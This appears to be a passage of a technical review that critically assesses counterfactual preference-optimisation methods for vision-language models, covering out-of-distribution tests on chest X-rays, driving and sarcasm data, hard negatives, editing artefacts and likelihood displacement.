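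CFPO uses the same parameters to predict with all the evidence visible and with some of it hidden. The model can therefore also widen the gap between the two predictions by getting worse when evidence is hidden, without getting better when it is visible. VIGIL limits this by reducing the weight of its added loss as the gap between the log-probabilities with and without the image grows. But it uses the absolute value of the gap, so the weight also falls when the answer is much more probable *without* the image, which is when the loss is most needed.

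*DeFacto* (2025) gives GRPO a clearer target by rewarding the model for answering "Unknown" when the evidence has been removed from an image. The model is penalised for guessing, and the penalty is larger if the guess is right. In *DeFacto*'s "random" cases, which appear to hide an irrelevant part of the image, the model still earns the reward for the ordinary answer, so it can't rely on the presence of a mask to decide when to answer "Unknown".

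None of these experiments compares counterfactual DPO with counterfactual GRPO on the same model and questions. Yu and colleagues compare CFPO only with other reinforcement learning methods. Xiao and colleagues include a GRPO baseline, but its reward is based on accuracy and uses no counterfactuals.

Liang and colleagues compare *CheXPO-v2*'s score of 86.0% with 79.7% for the original CheXPO and stress that the new method used 5,000 samples instead of 30,000. But each of the 5,000 samples is a question with eight generated answers, for a total of 40,000 answers, and the two methods start from different models. The test sets also seem to differ. For example, *CheXPO-v2*'s scores of 83.33% and 100% on questions about the patient's sex are consistent with a set of only six such questions, but the original's 76.54% isn't possible with so few.

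## Do the gains hold outside the training data?

A model can do well on new data and still rely on a shortcut if the spurious correlation also holds there. Doctors in many hospitals treat a pneumothorax with a drain, so a model that relies on the drain to detect the condition may also succeed on X-rays from a hospital outside its training data. A good test therefore needs both unfamiliar data and cases where the misleading feature points to the wrong answer.

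The reward models' three datasets favoured different habits of wording, which made it possible to test the models on data unlike their training data. On that data, reweighting raised accuracy from 68.1% to 78.5%. Among methods that train the answering model itself, Yang and colleagues ran the widest range of tests. They tested CPO++ on prompts containing false reasoning, on X-rays from other collections and on other driving data.

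### False reasoning in the prompt

The test closest to training reuses the X-rays from MS-CXR-T, the dataset used for CPO++'s main accuracy test. Yang and colleagues added altered reasoning to the prompt, in proportions of up to 80%, and checked whether the model still gave the right diagnosis. They also tested two partial versions of the method, one trained only with altered reasoning (the original CPO) and one trained only with look-alike images.

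| Training | Accuracy, normal prompt | Accuracy, 80% altered reasoning | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.4% | 46.7% | 29.7 |
| Altered reasoning only | 81.8% | 72.3% | 9.5 |
| Look-alike images only | 80.9% | 67.5% | 13.4 |
| Both (CPO++) | 83.3% | 78.1% | 5.2 |

CPO++'s lead over DPO grows from 6.9 to 31.4 points. On pneumothorax, the DPO model still performed adequately with small amounts of false reasoning, but its performance fell sharply at 80%.

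These differences are large, but the disturbance resembles the edits used in training. CPO++ learned to make altered reports less probable, and the test then gives it altered reasoning. If the same procedure produced both, the model could have learned to recognise the style of the alterations and discount any text written in it. The DPO model could not have learned this because it trained on random negatives. A fairer test would take the false reasoning from real reports about other patients, which are written in the same style as the true ones.

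The version trained with look-alike images gives the best sign in this test that the training made the model rely more on the image. Its added training examples pair a true report with the wrong X-ray, so they contain no altered text that the model could learn to reject by its style. This version scored 20.8 points higher than DPO under the disturbance, though that is a single reported score.

The test also provides little evidence about the failure that motivated the method, in which swapping "lung opacity" for "opacity" changed the diagnosis. Yang and colleagues plot CPO++'s attention after the same swap and find that it stays on the relevant parts of the X-ray. But the plot covers one example and shows attention rather than diagnoses. Its sentence also differs from the one in the DPO plot, mentioning pneumonia in the right lower lobe rather than describing the finding as nonspecific.

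### X-rays from other collections

Yang and colleagues next tested CPO++ on four public collections it had not been trained on, which they call a zero-shot test. The strongest earlier model in their comparison is CARZero, which scores how well an X-ray matches a sentence such as "There is pneumonia".

| Model | Open-I | PadChest | ChestXray14 | ChestXDet10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAD | 80.7 | 75.0 | 78.9 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
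| CARZero | 83.8 | 81.0 | 81.1 | 79.6 | 81.4 |
| CPO | 84.4 | 82.0 | 81.7 | 80.1 | 82.1 |
| CPO++ | 85.1 | 82.3 | 82.0 | 81.4 | 82.7 |

It isn't clear what these numbers measure. Yang and colleagues label them top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the model's first choice is right. But the scores for KAD and CARZero match the AUCs that *CARZero* (Lai, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports, with only the decimal point moved. So either CPO++'s scores are AUCs too and the label is wrong, or the table compares accuracies with AUCs.

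The first explanation seems more likely. CPO++ stays within two points of CARZero on all four collections, including PadChest with its 192 diseases, and accuracy rarely follows AUC so closely. Accuracy, unlike AUC, depends on the cut-off above which a model reports a disease. In one of Lai and colleagues' experiments on ChestXray14, two variants of their model had nearly the same AUC, 0.804 and 0.805, but accuracies of 81.3% and 42.0%. If CPO++'s scores are accuracies, we can't meaningfully compare them with the earlier models' AUCs.

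Yang and colleagues also make a copying error, giving two earlier models, CheXzero and MedKLIP, the same four scores (75.9, 62.9, 72.6 and 71.3). In Lai and colleagues' table, these scores belong to MedKLIP, and CheXzero has 72.6, 64.8, 71.2 and 64.0. The mistake doesn't affect CPO++'s own scores, but it suggests that the baselines came from a published table and not from new runs.

The test sets may not be the same. Lai and colleagues tested on 39,053 X-rays from PadChest, 22,433 from ChestXray14 and 542 from ChestXDet10. Yang and colleagues list about 48,000, 25,000 and 661 for the same datasets. A lead of 1.3 points over CARZero could easily come from a different selection of images. If the CPO++ scores are AUCs, CPO++ is also not the best model on PadChest. *RadZero* (2025), which also matches X-rays with text, reports beating CARZero there by 3.1 points. Since CARZero's published score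 is 81.0, RadZero would score about 84.1, compared with 82.3 for CPO++.

The comparison with DPO is more reliable, assuming Yang and colleagues measured all their own models in the same way. Average scores over the four collections were 80.9 for DPO, 82.1 with altered reasoning, 81.2 with look-alike images and 82.7 with both. The full method gains 1.8 points over DPO, compared with 6.9 on MS-CXR-T. Look-alike images alone add 4.5 points on MS-CXR-T but only 0.3 on the other collections.

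The metric may be one reason the gain is smaller. If CPO++ improved on MS-CXR-T partly by diagnosing pneumonia less readily, that change alone wouldn't raise its AUC, which depends on how well the model ranks patients. Another reason may be that some of what the model learned applies only to MIMIC-CXR, the source of MS-CXR-T.

It is also unclear how reliable a gain of 1.8 points is. The project page by Yang and colleagues describes the original CPO's improvements in generalisation as statistically significant, but its accuracy table gives single scores without error bars, as do the tables for CPO++. The larger collections have enough X-rays to keep sampling error small, but it is unknown how much the score would change if the same model were retrained with a different random seed.

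### A new hospital with the old correlation

Lai and colleagues note that ChestXDet10 is a subset of ChestXray14, so the four collections represent three sources.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also used ChestXray14, and 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain. A model that had learned the drain shortcut from MIMIC-CXR could therefore still score well on those cases. The average score over all diseases can't show whether CPO++ detects pneumothorax from the lung or from the drain. That would require separate scores for pneumothoraxes with a drain, pneumothoraxes without one, and drains without a pneumothorax.

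CheXPO has been tested even less on outside data. Liang and colleagues name two benchmarks, MIMIC-CXR-VQA and Medical-Diff-VQA, and both take their X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, as does the training set. They kept the original split between training and test data and dealt with images that appeared in more than one benchmark, so memorised X-rays are unlikely to explain the gains. But any correlation specific to MIMIC-CXR would appear in both the training and test data.

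Edited X-rays may be the most direct way to test a model under such a shift. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) trained a model called RadCF to make small, localised changes to chest X-rays. They evaluated it on three datasets with different kinds of shift and report that the edited images can be used to detect and reduce shortcut learning in a classifier. This supports the use of edited X-rays, but it isn't evidence about DPO because the classifier didn't learn from preferences.

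### Driving scenes from other datasets

For driving, Yang and colleagues trained on BDD-X, tested on two other datasets, and used a GPT model to grade the answers. One of these datasets, CODA-LM, has 500 test examples and focuses on rare objects and unusual situations on the road.

| Model | General perception | Corner cases | Driving suggestions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO++ | 55.6 | 85.2 | 65.5 | 68.8 |
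| Percept-DriveLM | 54.3 | 83.1 | 60.5 | 66.0 |
| CODA-VLM | 55.0 | 77.7 | 58.1 | 63.6 |
| CPO | 48.2 | 82.3 | 60.9 | 63.5 |
| GPT-4V | 57.5 | 56.3 | 63.3 | 59.0 |

Yang and colleagues credit the counterfactual training for CPO++'s high score on corner cases. The table gives little support for this, because it has no row for DPO or for Qwen2.5-VL before training. CPO already scored 82.3 on corner cases, and CPO++ adds only 2.9 points there, compared with 7.4 on general perception. If the look-alike images mainly helped with rare objects, one would expect the larger gain on corner cases. (CPO's three scores average 63.8, not the printed 63.5.)

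They also list CODA-LM as a robustness test rather than a zero-shot test. BDD-X is the only driving dataset they list for training, so the model probably wasn't trained on CODA-LM, but they don't say so.

DriveLM, with 216 examples, is explicitly a zero-shot test.

| Model | Description | Perception | Prediction and planning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO++ | 30.0 | 46.2 | 43.8 | 40.0 |
| Dolphins | 29.1 | 44.5 | 41.0 | 38.2 |
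| CPO | 28.8 | 42.0 | 38.4 | 36.4 |
| Video-ChatGPT | 16.8 | 34.8 | 37.7 | 29.8 |

The original CPO does worse than Dolphins, an earlier driving model, on all three parts of the test. CPO++ does better on all three, though a lead of 1.8 points on 216 graded answers could be chance. Again there is no DPO baseline. The table also doesn't include Qwen2.5-VL with ordinary fine-tuning on BDD-X, or without it, and the model might score close to 40 in either case. The comparison between CPO and CPO++ comes closest to isolating part of the method. The 3.6-point difference suggests that the look-alike images, the self-written reasoning chains or both helped on new driving data.

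### From Twitter to Reddit

Sarcasm detection provides a cleaner test of rejected images, because one study measures how removing them affects performance on both familiar and unfamiliar data. The task is to decide whether a post is sarcastic from its text and picture together. In one example, the text recommends a good breakfast, but the photograph shows a basic sandwich on a paper towel.

The usual training set, MMSD2.0, consists of Twitter posts and is a corrected version of an older dataset. Its makers removed some spurious cues, but others remain. Wu, Huang and Wu (2025), in *Beyond Spurious Signals*, found that the word "weather" and pictures of ceramic mugs occur with the label "sarcastic" more often than they would by chance. A model trained on these posts may learn to treat a mug as evidence of sarcasm.

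Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *S3-MSD*, trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on MMSD2.0 in three ways at once. The model writes explanations for its answers and learns from those that led to the right label. It also learns to produce a right answer after seeing one of its own wrong ones. For the third part, software creates a rejected image by covering an object in the photograph with noise, preferably an object that the text also mentions. The model then learns to give the right answer and its explanation a higher probability with the original image than with the noisy one. This is the same comparison as mDPO's image term, so the normalising terms $Z$ don't cancel.

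Zhu and colleagues use only posts that the model has sometimes classified correctly and sometimes incorrectly. For a sarcastic post, hiding the sandwich removes the evidence, so the right answer should become less probable. For a sincere post about breakfast, "not sarcastic" may remain the best answer even when the food is hidden, but the loss still lowers its probability. This is less of a mistake than it would be for the label alone, because the accompanying explanation may no longer fit the picture.

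The out-of-distribution test uses RedEval, a set of 1,004 Reddit posts whose texts are about half as long as those in MMSD2.0. The table gives accuracy averaged over five runs. STaR is an earlier method that also trains a model on its own successful explanations.

| Training | MMSD2.0 (Twitter) | RedEval (Reddit) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, labels only | 85.18% | 82.77% |
| STaR | 86.81% | 83.49% |
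| S3-MSD without rejected images | 87.31% | 84.64% |
| S3-MSD | 88.69% | 85.98% |

Training with rejected images adds 1.38 points on Twitter posts and 1.34 on Reddit posts, so almost all of the benefit carries over. But the gain should have been larger on Reddit if the rejected images had weakened a shortcut that works on Twitter and fails on Reddit. The shift between the two datasets may be too mild to reveal such an effect, since the model trained on labels alone loses only 2.4 points between them.

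Zhu and colleagues interpret their results differently. They report that S3-MSD improves on STaR by 2.98% on RedEval (Reddit) and 2.17% on MMSD2.0 (Twitter), and they credit the rejected images for the larger gain on Reddit. These are relative gains, equal to 2.49 and 1.88 points. Without the rejected images, S3-MSD still leads STaR by 1.15 points on Reddit and 0.50 on Twitter. Its lead is therefore wider on Reddit by 0.61 points with the rejected images and 0.65 without them, so something else in the method must be responsible for the difference.

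It is also unclear why rejected images help. Learning to detect patches of noise would be useless on the test images, which have none, so the model must have learned something more. But the loss also raises the probability of the right answer for posts that the model finds difficult, so removing the loss removes that extra training too. Putting the noise on an irrelevant part of the picture would show whether the choice of object matters.

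Zhu and colleagues also tried ordinary DPO on right and wrong responses instead of having the model correct its own mistakes. Accuracy fell on both datasets. They suspect that sarcasm can be explained in too many valid ways for one explanation to be clearly preferable to another.

### Subtracting what the background predicts

Wu, Huang and Wu use counterfactual examples for this task without preference pairs. They separate each post into its core content and its background. They mask the meaningful parts of the text and alter the most important regions of the image, then have the model classify what is left, so any confident answer must come from the background.

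Their simplest method leaves the model unchanged and corrects its predictions afterwards. With $p_0$ for the probabilities given the full post, $p_t$ for those given only the text background and $p_i$ for those given only the image background, the corrected scores are

$$\tilde p=p_0-\alpha\,p_i-\beta\,p_t,$$

where a search on validation data sets $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Suppose the model gives "sarcastic" a probability of 0.6 for the full post, 0.8 for the text background and 0.5 for the image background. With $\alpha=\beta=0.5$, the corrected score is −0.05 for "sarcastic" and +0.05 for "not sarcastic", so the answer changes. The correction requires three predictions for each post instead of one.

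A second method makes the correction during training. The model is trained to predict the right label for the full post and the *wrong* label for the background alone. This resembles the flipped preference that FIRE-MPO uses for X-rays with a hidden lesion, and it has a similar drawback. If a mug is irrelevant, the model should treat both labels as equally likely given only the mug. Training it on the opposite label could teach it to associate the mug with sincerity.

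As printed, the rule for choosing these examples selects posts whose background makes the right label *less* probable than the full post does. For example, if a sincere post has a mug in the picture and the background alone suggests sarcasm, the reversed label is "sarcastic", so training would strengthen the link between mugs and sarcasm.

Accuracy still improved. On MMSD2.0, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 86.74% after ordinary fine-tuning, 87.68% with the subtraction and 88.13% with reversed labels. The full system, which combines three specialised copies of the model with a router that selects which of them to use for each post, scored 88.42%. With the smaller InternVL2.5-4B, accuracy rose from 85.76% to 86.84%. On the sentiment dataset MVSA-Multi, the full system raised Qwen2-VL's accuracy from 69.79% to 72.08%.

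The router works poorly. It classified 2,233 of the 2,409 test posts as needing no correction, and it identified only 10 of the 154 posts that needed a correction for the image alone. With an ideal router, accuracy would be 92.40%. That figure overstates what a better router could achieve, because the ideal choice depends on how probable each input makes the right label, and the right label is unknown for a new post.

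Reversed labels improved Qwen2-VL's score by 1.39 points, almost exactly the gain from rejected images in S3-MSD on the same test set. This suggests that a preference loss isn't necessary for a gain of this size, though it doesn't establish that the two approaches are equally good, because the base models differ. Wu, Huang and Wu tested only on posts from the two datasets they trained on, so they have no counterpart to the Reddit result.

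### A different task or field

Zhu and colleagues also tested the S3-MSD training method on metaphors in internet memes. They used it to train another base model, BLIP2-2.7B, on a metaphor dataset. The model reached 88.23% accuracy, compared with 85.66% for BLIP2 without the method and 87.70% for the best earlier system. Because the model was trained on metaphors, this result does not show whether a model trained on sarcasm would work on them.

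The S-VCO and CFPO results come closer to testing transfer between tasks, since both methods improved scores on benchmarks that differ from their training questions. But those benchmarks cover many skills, and most don't reverse a known correlation. A model's average score can rise because it reads charts or does arithmetic better, even if it still relies on a particular shortcut.

Yang and colleagues claim "exceptional zero-shot cross-domain generalization" for CPO++. They list one training set for each field, MIMIC-CXR for medicine and BDD-X for driving, which suggests that they trained two separate models, although they don't say so. Either way, every field in the tests was also in the training data, so "cross-domain" here means new datasets within medicine or within driving. They do not report testing whether a model trained on altered X-ray reports also improves at describing street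 scenes, as it should if the training taught it a general habit of checking its reasoning against the image.

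## What explains the gains, and how far can they be trusted?

Yang and colleagues argue that CPO's gains arise because altered reports help the model separate the causal effect of its reasoning on the diagnosis from a hidden influence that distorts both. A simpler explanation is that an altered report is harder to tell from the true one than a random report is, so the model learns more from each pair. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

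### CPO's causal graph

In a causal graph, an arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B. CPO's graph has four variables: the input $X$ (image and prompt), the reasoning chain $T$, the prediction $Z$, and a hidden variable $D$, which Yang and colleagues call concept drift. The input and the hidden variable each affect both the chain and the prediction, and the chain also affects the prediction.

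$D$ is therefore a confounder, like the lockdowns in the recommendation example. Suppose fine-tuning gives a model two habits at once, writing "lung opacity" more often and diagnosing pneumonia more often. The phrase and the diagnosis will then occur together even if the phrase has no effect on the diagnosis. To measure the phrase's own effect, one has to change it while holding everything else fixed. Yang and colleagues write this effect as

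$$\psi=\mathbb{E}\big[Z_{T\leftarrow t,\,D\leftarrow d}-Z_{T\leftarrow t',\,D\leftarrow d}\big].$$

If $Z$ is the model's probability of pneumonia, $\psi$ is the average difference in that probability between chains $t$ and $t'$, with the hidden variable fixed at $d$.

Effects like this are often hard to measure in people but easy to measure in a language model, because software can put any chain in front of the answer and the model's parameters stay the same between runs. The "lung opacity" swap was one such comparison, and repeating it on thousands of X-rays would estimate $\psi$ for that change of wording.

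The hidden variable is harder to define. Yang and colleagues define drift as a change in the joint distribution of the text and the predicted result from one token to the next, but this happens whenever the model writes an informative word. If writing "consolidation" raises the probability of pneumonia, the model is reasoning as it should, yet the definition counts the change as drift. The definition therefore can't distinguish harmful drift from useful reasoning, which the method is supposed to do.

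The 2025 paper also claims that $D$ distorts the link between the input and the prediction. That would require an arrow from $D$ to $X$, which the graph doesn't have. Yang and colleagues corrected the claim in 2026 to say that $D$ distorts the link between the chain and the prediction. The correction didn't change the loss.

### What the loss compares

CPO uses the ordinary DPO loss with altered reports as the rejected items. Yang and colleagues say the reward difference incorporates $\psi$, but their formula contains only the probabilities of whole reports under the trained and reference models. They estimate neither $\psi$ nor $D$.

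Each report ends with a diagnosis, so the loss involves the link between the chain and the prediction. But it compares the true diagnosis after true findings with a false diagnosis after false findings, whereas $\psi$ compares the *same* diagnosis after two different chains. The extra loss in RC-DPO is closer to $\psi$ because it keeps the answer fixed and varies the chain. CFPO, by Yu and colleagues, also includes a measured counterfactual difference in its objective, but it changes the evidence from the image instead of the chain.

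The loss also sets no target for $\psi$. Ideally, $\psi$ should be zero when the two chains differ only by a synonym. When one chain contains false findings, the right value depends on whether the answer should follow the chain or the image, a question that also arises with RC-DPO.

A defender of CPO could reply that training can break a correlation without anyone estimating a causal effect. Similarly, random assignment in a trial balances differences between patients that nobody has measured. If the edits changed only the relevant findings, a habitual phrase would appear equally often in chosen and rejected reports, and the model couldn't use it to tell them apart.

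This reply is sound, but it makes the method depend on the quality of the edits rather than on the causal graph. Drift in the chain also can't explain the gain from pairs that contained only diagnoses, which was more than half of CPO's total gain.

### Counterfactual edits or just hard negatives?

The DPO baseline used random negatives, according to Yang and colleagues' project page. A random report may differ from the true one in dozens of ways, so the model can reject it without checking the disease in question. An altered report is a hard negative, meaning it is wrong but closely resembles the true report.

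A model can learn more from hard negatives because DPO gives more weight to pairs it separates by a smaller margin. If the model already prefers the true report by a margin of 2, the pair has a weight of 0.12. At a margin of 0.2 the weight is 0.45, almost four times as much. A close match also focuses the update on fewer words. When two reports differ mainly in whether they mention consolidation, the model has to learn something about consolidation or about some clue left by the editing.

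Work on charts supports the view that the pairs matter more than the loss. *Learning More from Less* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL on 4,000 counterfactual pairs whose charts differed in details such as a label, a value or an element's position. Its standard loss, which combines DPO on text and images, performed about as well as mDPO and S-VCO. All three beat SFT on 300,000 examples, though both the data and the training method differed in that comparison.

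Liang and colleagues found something similar with CheXPO's chest X-ray pairs. They tried four alternatives to DPO, including contrastive preference optimisation, an unrelated method also abbreviated to CPO. All four beat SFT, even without an exhaustive search for the best settings.

However, harder pairs aren't always better. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* (2026) notes that subtle differences between answers can make gradients unstable, so developers often discard such pairs. It argues that these pairs can still be useful with the right training procedure.

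To separate the two explanations, one could train four models from the same SFT model, with the same X-rays, the same loss and the same number of pairs. Only the reports would differ:

| Chosen report | Rejected report | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's original | Random real report | The existing baseline |
| Radiologist's original | Real report about a similar patient | Whether difficulty alone is enough |
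| Radiologist's original | Report rewritten to show another disease | CPO |
| Original, paraphrased by the rewriting model | Report rewritten to show another disease | CPO without the difference in style |

The similar-patient reports would have to be as difficult to reject as the rewritten ones. DPO margins can't measure this before training, when every margin is zero, but one could compare the probabilities the SFT model assigns to the rejected report and the true one. If the second model then did as well as the third, hard negatives would be enough to explain CPO's gain. If the third did better, the fourth would show whether the third's lead came from style.

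### Clues left by the editing

In the altered report that Yang and colleagues print, the findings are 57 words long, compared with 40 in the radiologist's version. The radiologist twice writes that a sign "may indicate" something, while the altered report uses "suggests" and "indicates". A model that had learned to reject longer or more confident reports would correctly prefer the radiologist's version without using the X-ray. Yang and colleagues instructed Med-PaLM to keep the same formatting but didn't mention length or tone.

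One example can't show that the whole dataset has this pattern. To check, one could train a text-only model to pick out the altered report in each pair and test it on new pairs. If it were nearly always right, as Li and colleagues' text-only reward model was on POVID, a model could learn CPO's preferences without the images.

Edits can also miss important features. In the weighted-sum model from the argument about DPO and confounders, a pair has no direct effect on the weight of a feature that is the same in both reports. Pairs that change only consolidation therefore don't directly affect the weights of other signs of pneumonia.

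Researchers found the same problem in text classification. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked people to reverse the sentiment of film reviews while changing little else. Classifiers trained only on the original reviews did badly on the revised ones, but classifiers trained on both versions did well on both.

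In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2022) found that a model trained on counterfactual examples may fail to learn useful features that the editors left unchanged, and that the edits can even strengthen spurious correlations. They concluded that a lack of variety in the edits limits how well the gains carry over to other data.

CPO replaces human editors with a language model, which makes it practical to produce hundreds of thousands of edits, but their variety still depends on the graph of diseases and attributes. For the film reviews, people rewrote positive reviews as negative and negative ones as positive, so signs of editing didn't reveal the label. In CPO, the altered report is always the rejected one, so signs of editing can reveal which report to reject. S-VCO avoids this problem for images by using each pair in both directions.

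### When the right answer becomes less probable

Even with a well-made pair, DPO can lower the probability of both the chosen and the rejected answer, an effect known as likelihood displacement. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may be worse than both.

Suppose an X-ray shows a small pneumothorax, and the rejected answer says that it is large. The model's probabilities might change like this:

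| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Small pneumothorax (chosen) | 50% | 30% |
| Large pneumothorax (rejected) | 30% | 3% |
| No pneumothorax (not in the pair) | 20% | 67% |

The chosen answer's log-ratio is −0.51 and the rejected answer's is −2.30. With $\beta=0.1$, the margin rises from 0 to 0.18 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.61. The model now ranks the pair better, but its most likely answer is that there is no pneumothorax.

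This couldn't happen if the model could adjust each answer's score separately. A small DPO step would then raise the chosen answer's score, lower the rejected answer's and leave the third unchanged, so the chosen answer would always become more probable. But the model computes both answers' scores with the same parameters, so lowering the score of "large pneumothorax" can also lower the score of "small pneumothorax".

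Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, argue that likelihood displacement is a primary cause of hallucinations in multimodal models. As words that describe the image lose probability, words favoured by the language prior gain it. Their method, ACPO, scales the rejected answer's reward by a factor $\alpha$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ACPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_w-\alpha\,\hat r_l\big),\qquad \alpha=\mathrm{clamp}\!\left(\frac{\hat r_w-\tau}{\hat r_l},\,0,\,1\right),\qquad \tau=0.1\,\big(|y_w|+|y_l|\big).$$

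Here $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, and $\tau$ is a target margin that grows with the answers' combined length in tokens. The software recalculates $\alpha$ for each batch and treats it as a constant during the update. Huang and colleagues keep $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.95.

A single pair with 30 tokens in total has $\tau=3$. If the rewards are +1 and −4, then $\alpha$ is (1 − 3)/(−4) = 0.5, and the scaled margin is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. The update weight is 0.047 for the chosen answer and half that, 0.024, for the rejected one. DPO's margin would be 5, with a weight of 0.007 for both. In this case, ACPO therefore pushes the rejected answer down harder than DPO does, and it favours the chosen answer only because it pushes that answer up even harder.

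The formula also makes the push against the rejected answer weakest, relative to the push for the chosen one, when it is most needed. If the rejected answer has become slightly more probable than under the reference model while the chosen answer's reward is still below the target, the fraction is negative and $\alpha$ drops to its minimum.

Huang and colleagues trained 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of InternVL3 on about 320,000 pairs. Under DPO, the chosen answers' reward rose at first and then declined to about +2, while the rejected answers' reward fell to −25. Under ACPO, the chosen answers' reward ended near +10 and the rejected answers' near −20. The DPO result, which Huang and colleagues describe as a collapse, was a partial loss of an earlier gain. With $\beta=0.1$, a reward of +2 is a log-ratio of +20, so on average the chosen answers were still far more probable than before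 training.

On POPE, the yes-or-no test for invented objects, DPO made both models worse and ACPO made them slightly better than before training:

| Model | Before | DPO | ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 88.80 | 86.85 | 89.32 |
| InternVL3-14B | 88.48 | 86.89 | 89.22 |

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 turns ACPO back into DPO, so the change in the loss caused the difference in results. Likelihood displacement is a less certain explanation, because ACPO changes the overall strength of the updates as well as the balance between the two answers, as the 30-token example shows. The training data are also private, so other researchers can't repeat the experiment exactly.

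### Nine variants on two medical models

A broader comparison, *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), gives less reason for optimism about DPO in medicine. Kim, Lee and colleagues used nine variants of DPO to train two models of about 7 billion parameters, LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision. They drew 10,000 instructions from each model's original training data and used them for both SFT and the preference pairs.

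The evaluation covered 8,231 questions from three question-answering datasets, VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA. It also covered captions for 164 images from AMBOSS, a medical exam platform, and reports on 1,031 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. To grade captions and reports, a language model split each reference text into individual statements. Completeness is the share of these statements that the tested model's output supports, and contradiction is the share it contradicts. The table gives average accuracy on the questions and completeness for the reports.

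| Training | LLaVA-Med: questions | LLaVA-Med: reports | HuatuoGPT: questions | HuatuoGPT: reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 15.83 | 49.1 | 21.81 |
| SFT | 41.0 | 10.96 | 51.9 | 21.91 |
| False answer written by GPT-4o | 41.3 | 11.02 | 53.2 | 22.34 |
| The same, with extra weight on the right answer | 42.0 | 13.12 | 51.7 | 22.36 |
| Model's answer to a noisy image | 39.0 | 17.70 | 51.1 | 22.50 |
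| The same, with extra weight on the right answer | 40.6 | 13.13 | 52.4 | 22.05 |
| Best and worst of the model's own answers | 39.0 | 18.33 | 52.7 | 22.10 |
| Noise over the whole image | 40.0 | 12.24 | 49.6 | 22.80 |
| Noise on the relevant region | 41.0 | 11.34 | 52.4 | 22.21 |
| mDPO | 41.9 | 12.75 | 50.9 | 21.51 |
| MMedPO | 40.1 | 10.82 | 51.8 | 22.07 |

All nine DPO variants answered more questions correctly than the untrained model, but so did SFT. Each variant was tested on two models, and only seven of the 18 results beat SFT on the same model. Only one variant beat SFT on both, by 0.3 points on LLaVA-Med and 1.3 on HuatuoGPT. It used false answers written by GPT-4o, which makes it the closest of the nine to CPO. Seven of the nine variants made LLaVA-Med's reports less complete, as did SFT.

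Two of the variants add a term that directly raises the probability of the right answer, which should counteract likelihood displacement. This term improved question answering in three of four comparisons, but it did not reliably reduce false statements. With it, the rate at which LLaVA-Med's captions contradicted the reference rose from 13.93% to 19.15% with GPT-4o's false answers, and from 11.63% to 21.23% with answers to noisy images.

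A low contradiction rate can also be misleading. Noise over the whole image cut LLaVA-Med's contradiction rate on captions from 19.56% to 9.35%, but completeness also fell, from 9.11% to 8.22%. The contradiction rate can fall because captions describe less of the image or describe things that the reference doesn't mention.

Kim and colleagues also had experts review the outputs. Before DPO training, LLaVA-Med misread the image in 90% of its captions, severely in 82.5% and slightly in 7.5%. After training with one of the DPO variants, severe misreadings fell to 50% but slight ones rose to about 30%, so roughly 80% of captions still contained a misreading. All the exact percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests the experts may have reviewed as few as 40 captions per model.

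They then built pairs to target four kinds of visual error seen in these outputs, by changing key words in the text and retrieving similar images that didn't match the original description. LLaVA-Med's accuracy on the questions rose to 45.6%, 4.6 points above SFT and 3.6 above the best of the nine variants. This again suggests that the choice of pairs matters more than the choice of loss, but it doesn't show whether the gain comes from targeting those errors or just from using harder pairs.

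The comparison doesn't include CPO or CPO++. Kim and colleagues adapted most of the methods from work on everyday images, which may explain some of the poor results.

### Repeated runs and larger models

The CPO scores come from the team that developed the method. Yang and colleagues presented CPO in the main track of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025 and released their code and data, so other groups can try to reproduce the results. Their 2026 paper reports CPO accuracies identical to those from 2025 on all five findings, so it doesn't appear to have retested the original method.

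Some of the gains are too large to be explained by the choice of test cases. With 1,326 cases and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error is about 1.1 points, and it is larger for any finding that experts labelled in only some of the cases. CPO's 14.5-point lead over DPO on consolidation is many times the standard error, but the 1.5-point difference between the average scores of CPO++ and CPO is much less certain.

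Sampling error also doesn't include the variation between training runs. Huang and colleagues report that ACPO's gains over DPO on the main hallucination benchmarks were statistically significant (p < 0.01) in a bootstrap test, which repeatedly resamples the results. This test can show that a gain doesn't depend on a few questions, but measuring how much the gain varies between runs requires retraining the model. Zhu and colleagues averaged five runs in their sarcasm experiments, which is a better approach for future tests.

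Evidence on whether the gains persist in larger models is mixed. ACPO led DPO on POPE by 2.5 points at 8 billion parameters and by 2.3 at 14 billion. But the noise-aware method of Zhang and colleagues had a much smaller lead over DPO at 13 billion parameters than at 7 billion. Published results for CPO and CPO++ cover only Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A larger model may make fewer of the errors that these methods correct. In Kim and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 answered 58.1% of the medical questions correctly, compared with 53.2% for the best model trained with any of the nine variants.
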